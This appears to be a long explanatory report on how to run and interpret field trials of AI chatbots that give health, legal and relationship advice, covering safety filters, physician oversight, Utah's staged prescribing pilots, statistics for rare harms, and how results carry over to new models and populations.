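Luettgau and colleagues protected participants in the UK advice trial by having a small language model check every GPT-4o reply before the participant saw it. Whenever it flagged a reply as harmful, GPT-4o had to write another one. No person read the conversations as they happened. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors had written criteria for harmful advice and graded example replies, and the researchers trained the small model on these grades.

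The researchers later read the flagged replies and concluded that 0.09 percent of all replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96 percent) would have received at least one such reply. Allowing for chance, the true share of participants in similar conversations could be between about 0.6 and 1.4 percent. Instructing GPT-4o to prioritise safety did not clearly change how often it wrote harmful replies.

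Those 22 are only the cases the filter caught. In tests, it correctly sorted 96 percent of examples into safe and harmful, but the tests left out examples from the middle of the five-level harm scale, which are probably the hardest to classify. Reading a random sample of unflagged replies would have shown how many harmful ones got through.

The filter hardly affected the trial's main result. Even if all 22 people would have acted differently after a harmful reply, the share who followed the advice would have changed by less than 1 percentage point. But the trial can't show how people respond to harmful advice. Luettgau and colleagues also warn against concluding from their results that chatbots without such a filter are safe.

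A watching physician affects every conversation. In the Boston study, one of seven trained physicians followed each chat by screen sharing, out of the patient's sight. The physician had to interrupt if someone seemed at immediate risk of harm, the chat was causing serious distress, the chatbot's replies could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. No physician stopped a chat.

Physicians spoke up in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE about the date of an operation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats. Two of the three remarks concerned emergency care, the decision that would be most important to observe in a safety study.

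After each chat with AMIE, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The patient then filled in a survey about AMIE, so some of the reported satisfaction may have been with the physician. Researchers could avoid this by giving patients the survey before they talk to the physician, unless the physician has something urgent to tell them.

Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients and anyone booked for a mental health problem. Even so, one pregnancy-related and one mental health issue came up during the chats, because the patient wanted to discuss something other than the reason given for the appointment. Safety plans therefore need to cover the problems a study tries to exclude.

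Larger trials have to use software to look for participants in danger, and most of its alarms may be false. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, about 15 people in a trial of 10,000 would show such signs each week. A detector that caught all 15 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would produce about 115 alarms a week, about 100 of them false.

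Responding to signs that a participant is at risk can bias the trial. If researchers read only the chatbot group's messages, only that group will get calls from a counsellor, and any benefit of the calls will look like a benefit of the chatbot. Researchers should ask both groups the same safety questions on the same days, respond to the answers in the same way, and report how often they stepped in.

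Researchers also need to decide in advance whom to call if a participant is in danger. Utah's agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot for teenagers, requires the company to refer severe cases to trusted adults (TechBuzz News, 2024). A referral could make things worse if the danger comes from an adult at home, so participants should be able to choose the contact when they join.

### What zero incidents can show

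No safety stops in 98 patients sounds reassuring, but the true rate could still be about 3 percent. Suppose that each conversation has a probability p of needing a stop. The chance that none of n conversations needs one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, researchers usually look for the p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

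When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 98 patients it gives 3/98, or about 3 percent.

| Patients with no incident | Highest plausible rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the shortcut gives 30%) | AMIE patients seen before a planned safety pause |
| 98 | 3% | AMIE patients in the analysis |
| 500 | 0.6% | Second stage of the Utah acne pilot |
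| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | |

To rule out an incident rate above 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 patients with no incidents. If one incident occurred, they would need about 4,700 patients.

The rule works only if every conversation carries the same risk. In Boston, the researchers switched to a smaller, faster version of Google's Gemini model after 50 conversations because the first version had become slow. For each version separately, the highest plausible rate is about 6 percent. The result also applies only to patients like those in the study, whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care.

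### Loosening supervision in stages

Having physicians watch 3,000 conversations would be expensive, so some trials reduce supervision as evidence builds up. In Utah's acne pilot, adults answer questions and scan their faces with an app from the company Nolla Health, which can prescribe only a short list of creams and other topical treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describe three stages:

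1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, a physician reviews a random 10 percent of prescriptions each month, along with any case that involved a side effect or that the app passed to a human.

To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. With only 100 patients, the first two are weak tests. Agreement on 95 of 100 prescriptions is compatible with a true rate as low as 89 percent, and no serious events in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of 3 percent. Physicians may also approve a finished prescription that they would not have written themselves. They could test this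 by writing their own plan first for a random sample of patients.

The third stage could miss rare mistakes. If 5 of a month's 1,000 prescriptions were wrong, there would be a 59 percent chance that a random tenth included none of them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that such designs make human review occasional instead of continuous. A draft law that Utah published in November 2026 would define meaningful review more strictly. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider would have to evaluate each output for the individual patient before the patient receives it. Only the first stage of the acne pilot would meet this definition.

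Still, the pilot is closer to ordinary use than the Boston study was, because patients in the later stages receive treatment that no physician has checked first. Everyone in the pilot uses the app, so the pilot can't show whether patients do better than they would have with a dermatologist or without treatment.

### Who can stop a trial

The power to stop a trial matters most when people disagree about the evidence. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which could only advise, complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every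 renewal.

That was a reasonable defence of the first stage but not of the later ones. The state has since tightened the rule for leaving the first stage, which now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. The original rule required only 250 in total, so the pilot could have advanced with hardly any evidence about the rarer medicines.

The office that runs the pilots can end them at any time, but its goals include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. Clinical trials often have an independent committee that reviews the results during the trial and can see which group is doing worse. The researchers don't see these early results, so the results don't influence how they recruit or treat people.

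The committee needs to agree in advance on a rule for pausing the trial. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 normally suffers serious harm during a trial, and 2,000 people get the chatbot. About two of them would be harmed anyway. If the chatbot didn't change the risk, a rule to pause at six cases would pause the trial only 1.7 percent of the time. But if the chatbot tripled the risk, the same rule would pause the trial only 55 percent of the time. Because counts alone can miss an increase in rare harms, the committee should also investigate each case as it happens.

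Utah has an automatic rule of this kind. A severe adverse event must be reported within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to checking every prescription until the problem is resolved.

### Linking chats to medical and court records

Researchers often have to link a chat to a hospital or court record to find out what the person did afterwards. In one Boston study, a hospital employee removed identifying details from every transcript by hand, and a member of the study team checked the transcripts before they went to Google.

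Removing names may not be enough to hide who participants are, because people describe their lives in detail. A chat about a dismissal from a small bakery in a particular month could be matched to a public lawsuit. It would be safer to link the chats and records inside a secure system and let researchers take out only categories and totals, such as whether the chatbot advised suing and whether the person sued. Someone other than the researchers can hold the list that connects names to study numbers.

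Researchers also have to tell participants what they can't keep private. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from selling patients' data and requires that identities be removed from individual records sent to outside auditors, but it allows disclosure under a court order or subpoena. In a study of lawsuits, a participant's opponent might seek the researchers' copy of a chat in which the participant admits a weakness in their case.

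A clear warning that researchers may link chats to participants' records may lead people to tell the chatbot less, which changes the first step of the process being studied. Donated chat histories avoid this problem because people wrote them before they heard of the study. In a trial, researchers could ask a random half of participants for permission to link their records before the chat and the other half afterwards, then compare how much the two groups disclosed. Both groups should know from the start that they are in a study.

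Chats also contain information about people who never agreed to take part, such as when a wife describes her husband's drinking. Researchers can delete details about other people that they don't need for the analysis.

### Depending on a company

Researchers may depend on a company for money, for the product or for data, and each gives it a different kind of influence.

Google's parent company paid for the AMIE study, and many of the researchers worked for Google. The main safety result was somewhat independent of Google because the hospital's physicians decided whether to stop a chat. But one of the two physicians who scored AMIE's diagnoses was affiliated with both Google and the hospital. One of the physicians overseeing the Utah pilot is also Nolla Health's chief medical adviser, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot's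 progress depends on agreement between the app and physicians, so it would be better if none of the physicians measuring that agreement had a stake in the company.

A company that supplies the product can change or withdraw it during a trial. Researchers should agree on a fixed version beforehand, or at least record every change. The main risk with data is that the company decides what outsiders can see. Utah says it verifies the key figures in companies' monthly reports and has outside auditors examine the decision logs.

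Government funding reduces these problems but does not remove them. The UK AI Security Institute ran the advice trial and does not sell chatbots, but some of the researchers had worked at Limbic, a company that makes AI for mental health care. Whoever pays, the researchers should register their main outcomes before the trial and keep the right to publish without the funder's approval. People with no stake in the product should hold the list of group assignments and repeat the main analysis.

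## How far a result carries over to new models and other people

Companies replace their models faster than researchers finish trials of them. Bean and colleagues published the Oxford study more than a year after collecting their data. One of the models they tested, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024. The Kenyan trial and the UK advice trial also used GPT-4o, and the Pakistani judges' chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. By December 2026 all of these models were several generations old. Anyone relying on these trials has to judge how much the results depended on the model and how much on the people using it.

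### Are the old results out of date?

Newer models give better answers, which is one argument for treating results from older models as out of date. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, cite scores from HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 realistic health conversations. GPT-4o scored 32 percent, and o3, a later OpenAI model that is now also old, scored 60 percent.

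The opposing view is that what people tell the model and what they do with its answer limit how much it helps them, and that a better model may change neither. Sivanathan and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Atman Labs, argue that models are weak at gathering information rather than short of medical knowledge. They cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When given the complete history, the models indicated in 5.2 percent of cases that they could not yet decide. When given only a fifth of it, they did so in 13.8 percent.

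That test supports the second position less than it seems to. Failing to ask questions is a flaw in the model that developers can correct, as Breda and colleagues did with agents that asked more questions. A better model could therefore draw out different information from people as well as give them different answers.

Better test scores don't guarantee better answers about real patients. Normand and colleagues had a 2025 OpenAI model review the medicines of 277 patients from their health records. It flagged a problem in every patient who had one, but found all the problems and proposed the right response in only 46.9 percent of cases. The model failed to take account of the patient's circumstances six times as often as it made factual errors, and other leading models of the time failed in similar ways. A single clinician judged the answers, and no patient or doctor used them, so the study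 doesn't show how the answers would affect people's decisions.

The table shows what each position implies for the six links and how researchers could test it.

| Link | Why a newer model might do better | Why it might not | How to compare an old and a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What the person tells the model | It asks for missing details | People don't notice what matters | New conversations, with chance deciding who gets which model |
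| 2. What it answers | It knows more and makes fewer errors | It applies general rules to unusual cases | Send both models the same saved messages |
| 3. What the person understands | It writes more clearly | Longer answers bury the important line | Show new readers saved answers from both |
| 4. What the person intends | It gives better reasons | People trust it no more than before | Ask about plans before and after |
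| 5. What the person does | It helps with practical steps, such as booking | Cost, waiting times and fear are the same | Follow people up in a field experiment |
| 6. What results | More people get suitable care | The care may not be available | Check records |

The Oxford results suggest how much people would gain from a model that only gave better answers. The number of participants who named a relevant condition was only about half the number whose chats mentioned one. If that ratio held for a new model that mentioned a relevant condition in every chat, about half of its users would name one, which is roughly what the control group achieved without a chatbot. For users to do clearly better than that group, the model would also have to make its answers easier to pick out and remember.

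In the Kenyan trial, most of the red alerts were already good advice, so a newer model might help more by flagging problems that GPT-4o missed or by wording its alerts so that clinicians act on them.

### Keeping the protocol and swapping the model

Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the study with a new model and keeping the recruitment, questions, outcomes and scoring unchanged. The first position would be right if good answers in the chats and good decisions afterwards increased by a similar amount, and the second would be right if the answers improved but the decisions hardly did.

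Researchers who repeat a study with a new model need to assign people at random to the old and new models over the same period. Comparing the new results with the published ones is not enough, because the participants have changed as well as the model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run experiments on how access to AI affects people's performance. The problems the experts described included users who become more skilled and control groups whose ordinary tools now contain AI.

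Checking whether results have changed for reasons other than the model requires an old model that still runs. Companies withdraw models from their own services, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can keep using it. Llama 3, one of the three models in the Oxford study, can be downloaded, so later studies could use it as a fixed point of comparison. If people using Llama 3 did much better in 2027 than in 2024, the model could not be the reason.

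The new model also has to stay the same during the study, but a company can change the model, its safety filters or its settings partway through. Of the nine problems that Paskov and colleagues describe, this is the only one they class as specific to language models. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), which evaluates a tool that matches patients to clinical trials, treats any substantial change to the underlying model, the instructions or the database as a new version that needs testing again at each site.

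Locking the model version also has a drawback, because people at home use whatever version the company is running that day. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to let models change during a trial, under the trial's own rules and with continuous monitoring. This suits researchers who want to know how a service affects its users, while a locked version is more suitable for finding out which model is better.

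### A standing trial

Starting a new trial for every model wastes time on recruitment, ethical approval and software. In a *platform trial*, researchers set these up once, then add and drop treatments while the trial runs. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments this way from 2020.

For chatbots, it could work as follows:

1. Researchers fix the outcomes, the scoring and the rules for adding and dropping models.
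2. Chance assigns each participant to one of the current models or to a control group.
3. When a company releases an important new model, the researchers add a group for it.
4. They drop a model when its result is clear, when it appears harmful, or when few people still use it.
5. They compare each model only with control participants who joined while that model was in the trial.

The last rule matters because the control group does better as search engines and other tools improve. In this invented example, each year has its own control group of the same size.

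| | Chose correctly with the model | Chose correctly in that year's control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 2027 | 55% | 50% | +5 points |
| Model B, 2028 | 60% | 58% | +2 points |

A researcher who pooled the two control groups would compare model B with their average of 54 percent and report an effect of 6 points, three times the true effect. The table also can't show which model is better, because the people who used model B may have been more experienced. To find out, researchers need to keep model A in the trial for a few months after adding model B.

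Testing several models against a shared control group takes fewer participants than running a separate trial for each. With 1,000 people per group, testing three models takes 6,000 people in separate trials but 4,000 in one trial with a shared control group.

A trial of chatbots may eventually have to change what it compares new models with. The RECOVERY trial found in June 2020 that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives, and doctors then began giving it as part of ordinary care, including to patients in the control group. A chatbot trial will reach the same point when most people in its control group consult a chatbot anyway. After that, researchers can compare a new model with the one people normally use, but can no longer compare it with using none. *Adding experimental treatment arms to Multi-Arm Multi-Stage platform trials in progress* (2020) examines how to add new treatments to a running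 trial, and *Design of platform trials with a change in the control treatment arm* (2023) examines how to change the control.

A platform trial is impractical in some settings when take-up is low. With take-up as low as in the Chinese hospital, a trial would need about 25,000 people per group to detect a 5-point effect on users. To finish within six months, a trial comparing one model with a control group would have to enrol about 1,900 people a week. A hospital network or a large app could manage that. A university team could more easily run a standing trial of arranged sessions, in which everyone uses the model they are assigned.

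### Retesting only the link that changed

If a study reports separately how good a model's advice was, how many people understood it and how many followed it, later researchers may not have to repeat the whole study. Suppose a company releases a model that knows more medicine but writes and asks questions much as the old one did. Researchers could send it the messages that real patients sent the old model and have doctors score the replies. They could then combine the new score with the earlier figures for how many people understood and followed the advice.

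Chen and colleagues sent their patients' opening messages to six other models. Reusing saved messages this way works best for first replies, because once a new model has asked a different question, the patient's saved second message no longer fits the conversation.

The shortcut also assumes that changing one link does not affect the others. A model that adds three more warnings to each answer may score higher with doctors but leave patients more confused. If the share of good answers rises from 80 to 95 percent but the share of people who understand them falls from 70 to 55 percent, the share who get good advice and understand it falls from 56 to 52 percent. Researchers should check the third link whenever answers become noticeably longer or differently worded, and repeat the whole study from time to time.

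### Calibrating simulated users

Simulated users would make it cheap to retest the first two links with every new model, but the Oxford team's simulated patients were poor guides to real ones. McKinney and colleagues note that simulated users typically need validation of their own. Researchers could build and check a better simulator in four steps:

1. Collect conversations in which real people describe a set of cases to a model.
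2. Measure what people leave out, how vaguely they write, how often they answer the model's questions and when they give up.
3. Adjust the simulator until it does these things about as often as people do.
4. Use it to predict how people will do on new cases and with a different model, then check the predictions with real people.

The fourth step is needed because a simulator, with enough adjustment, can match almost any set of conversations without being able to predict new ones. The Oxford study used ten scenarios and three models. A simulator's makers could adjust it using seven of the scenarios and two of the models, then predict the results for the other three scenarios with the third model. The predictions should match the differences between scenarios as well as the average. If real people score 20 points lower on one scenario than on another, the simulator should show roughly the same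 difference.

Deleting information from a case, as in the headache test, doesn't make a simulated user realistic, because real patients don't leave things out at random. They may omit a symptom because it embarrasses them or seems unrelated to the problem. The calibration will also go out of date as people learn how to talk to chatbots. It can't cover the last two links, because a simulated patient doesn't have to take time off work to see a doctor.

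### From young first-time users to an older population

A result may also fail to carry over because the participants differed from the people who will use the model. *Reweighting* corrects for differences that researchers have measured. The researchers estimate the effect separately in each group of participants, then average the estimates, weighting each by that group's share of the new population.

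In this invented example, a trial offers a chatbot to 2,000 people who have never used one and compares them with 2,000 similar people who don't get the offer. Most people in both groups are young. The trial measures how much the offer changes the share of people who choose the right kind of care. A health service wants to know how much the same offer would change that share among its patients, who are mostly older and have never used a chatbot either.

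| Age | Effect of the offer | Share of the trial | Share of the health service's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | +8 points | 80% | 20% |
| 40 to 64 | +4 points | 15% | 35% |
| 65 and over | −2 points | 5% | 45% |

effect in the trial = 0.80 × 8 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × (−2) = 6.9 points

projected effect = 0.20 × 8 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.45 × (−2) = 2.1 points

The projection is also much less certain. If about half of people would choose correctly anyway, the 95 percent confidence interval for the trial's own result runs from about 3.8 to 10.0 points. The projection's interval is wider, from about −4.8 to 9.0, because the 100 people aged 65 and over in each group get nearly half of the weight. Researchers who know in advance that they want to help older people should recruit more of them.

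The projection assumes that, within each age group, the offer would have the same average effect on the health service's patients as on the trial's participants. This may well be false, because people over 65 who volunteer for a chatbot trial are probably healthier and more comfortable with technology than others their age. Researchers can also adjust for health and education if they recorded them in both populations, but not for differences that nobody measured.

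Reweighting also can't supply information about people missing from the trial. If a fifth of the health service's patients already used chatbots every day, the trial would have no participants like them. Someone with two years' experience might give the chatbot a fuller history, or might have stopped checking its answers.

### Clinics, courts and countries

Results from a clinic without a doctor may not apply to a hospital staffed by specialists. Compared with clinical officers, specialists make fewer of the mistakes that a tool like the Kenyan one can catch, and they may notice sooner when the tool is wrong, so both the benefit and the harm could be smaller. For patients at home, the difference may lie in the fifth link, because advice to see a doctor today is useful only where they can get an appointment.

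In courts, the effect depends on what delays cases. If judges spend most of their time reading and writing, a tool like JudgeGPT could help them finish more cases. If cases are waiting for witnesses or lawyers, the tool will save judges' time without shortening the queue. A court with no backlog can't resolve many more cases than people file, so the main outcome that Mehmood and colleagues reported would barely change there, even if the tool worked perfectly. Researchers in such a court would do better to measure judges' hours or the quality of their decisions.

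Rules on liability and legal costs can affect what a chatbot says, how people respond and how much harm its mistakes do. If Chen and colleagues are right that fear of lawsuits makes AI companies cautious about medicines, a company might make its chatbot less cautious in countries where patients rarely sue. Doctors who fear lawsuits may also be more willing to order a test that a chatbot has suggested. In the United States each side in a legal dispute usually pays its own lawyer, while in England the loser of a larger case usually has to pay much of the winner's costs. A chatbot that encourages someone to bring a weak claim could therefore do more financial harm in England, even if people in both countries followed its advice equally often.

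A model with good medical knowledge may also lack knowledge of the local health system. Some of the failures that Normand and colleagues found were errors about how the National Health Service delivers care in practice. Such errors could differ from country to country, so McKinney and colleagues' advice to test at other sites applies even to models with excellent medical knowledge.

Before repeating a foreign trial in full, researchers can check with little work what people in the new setting do without the model. The Oxford control group could use the National Health Service's website, and people elsewhere may have nothing like it. If 80 percent of people already choose the right kind of care, a chatbot can raise that share by at most 20 percentage points, compared with 60 points if only 40 percent do.

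### What guidelines and authorities ask for

Readers can't judge whether a result carries over if the paper leaves out the model's version or what the control group used. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for reporting trials, is the guideline for randomised trials of AI in medicine. It covers the version of the AI, how users supplied information to it, and how its output contributed to decisions. The EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines, also lists CHART, a guideline for studies of chatbots' health advice that six journals published simultaneously. CHART is mainly for studies of how well chatbots perform, so it is most useful for the second link. McKinney and colleagues also mention TRIPOD-LLM, which is for medical studies of language models in general, and say that many journals now require authors to follow a reporting guideline. All these guidelines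 are for medicine, so researchers who study legal or relationship advice have to adapt them.

Better reporting can't make up for a shortage of large studies. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials using real-world data. The 16 experiments that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts had a median of 110 participants, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of them. If an experiment splits 110 people evenly between two groups and measures an outcome that half of people normally have, it can reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more.

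NIST's ARIA programme is the best-known official attempt at field testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, according to Amironesei and colleagues. In the questionnaire that NIST (2025) used, field testers rated how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip. Their ratings measure intention, the fourth link, and don't show whether they cooked the meal or took the trip. NIST followed the pilot with an evaluation planning manual in September 2026. An organisation can use the approach to test its own product, but ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

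NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) is closer to the subject than its earlier work. (SI stands for super intelligence.) It covers how to measure *uplift*, which means how much access to AI changes what people can do. The draft is open for comment until 22 February, so the guidance is not final. Researchers who study advice could use the consultation to ask for standards on measuring harmful changes in decisions as well as improvements in performance.

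The UK AI Security Institute ran the UK advice trial, but it is a research body and can't require companies to run similar ones. It also coordinates a network of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, Kenya and the European Union. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance in July. The guidance covers automated tests, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes as scoring answers without direct human judgement. These tests can show whether a new model's answers have improved, but not what people do with those answers. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST acknowledges a similar limit in its own draft guidance, which describes automated benchmarks as less effective for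 evaluations that involve people.

Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in December 2024, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a plan that sets out future changes and how it will test each one. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. But a product normally counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and British and EU law take a similar approach. Many general chatbots fall outside these rules because their makers don't offer them for diagnosis or treatment, although people use them for both. A company can usually replace the model behind such a chatbot without showing a health regulator how the change affects users' decisions.
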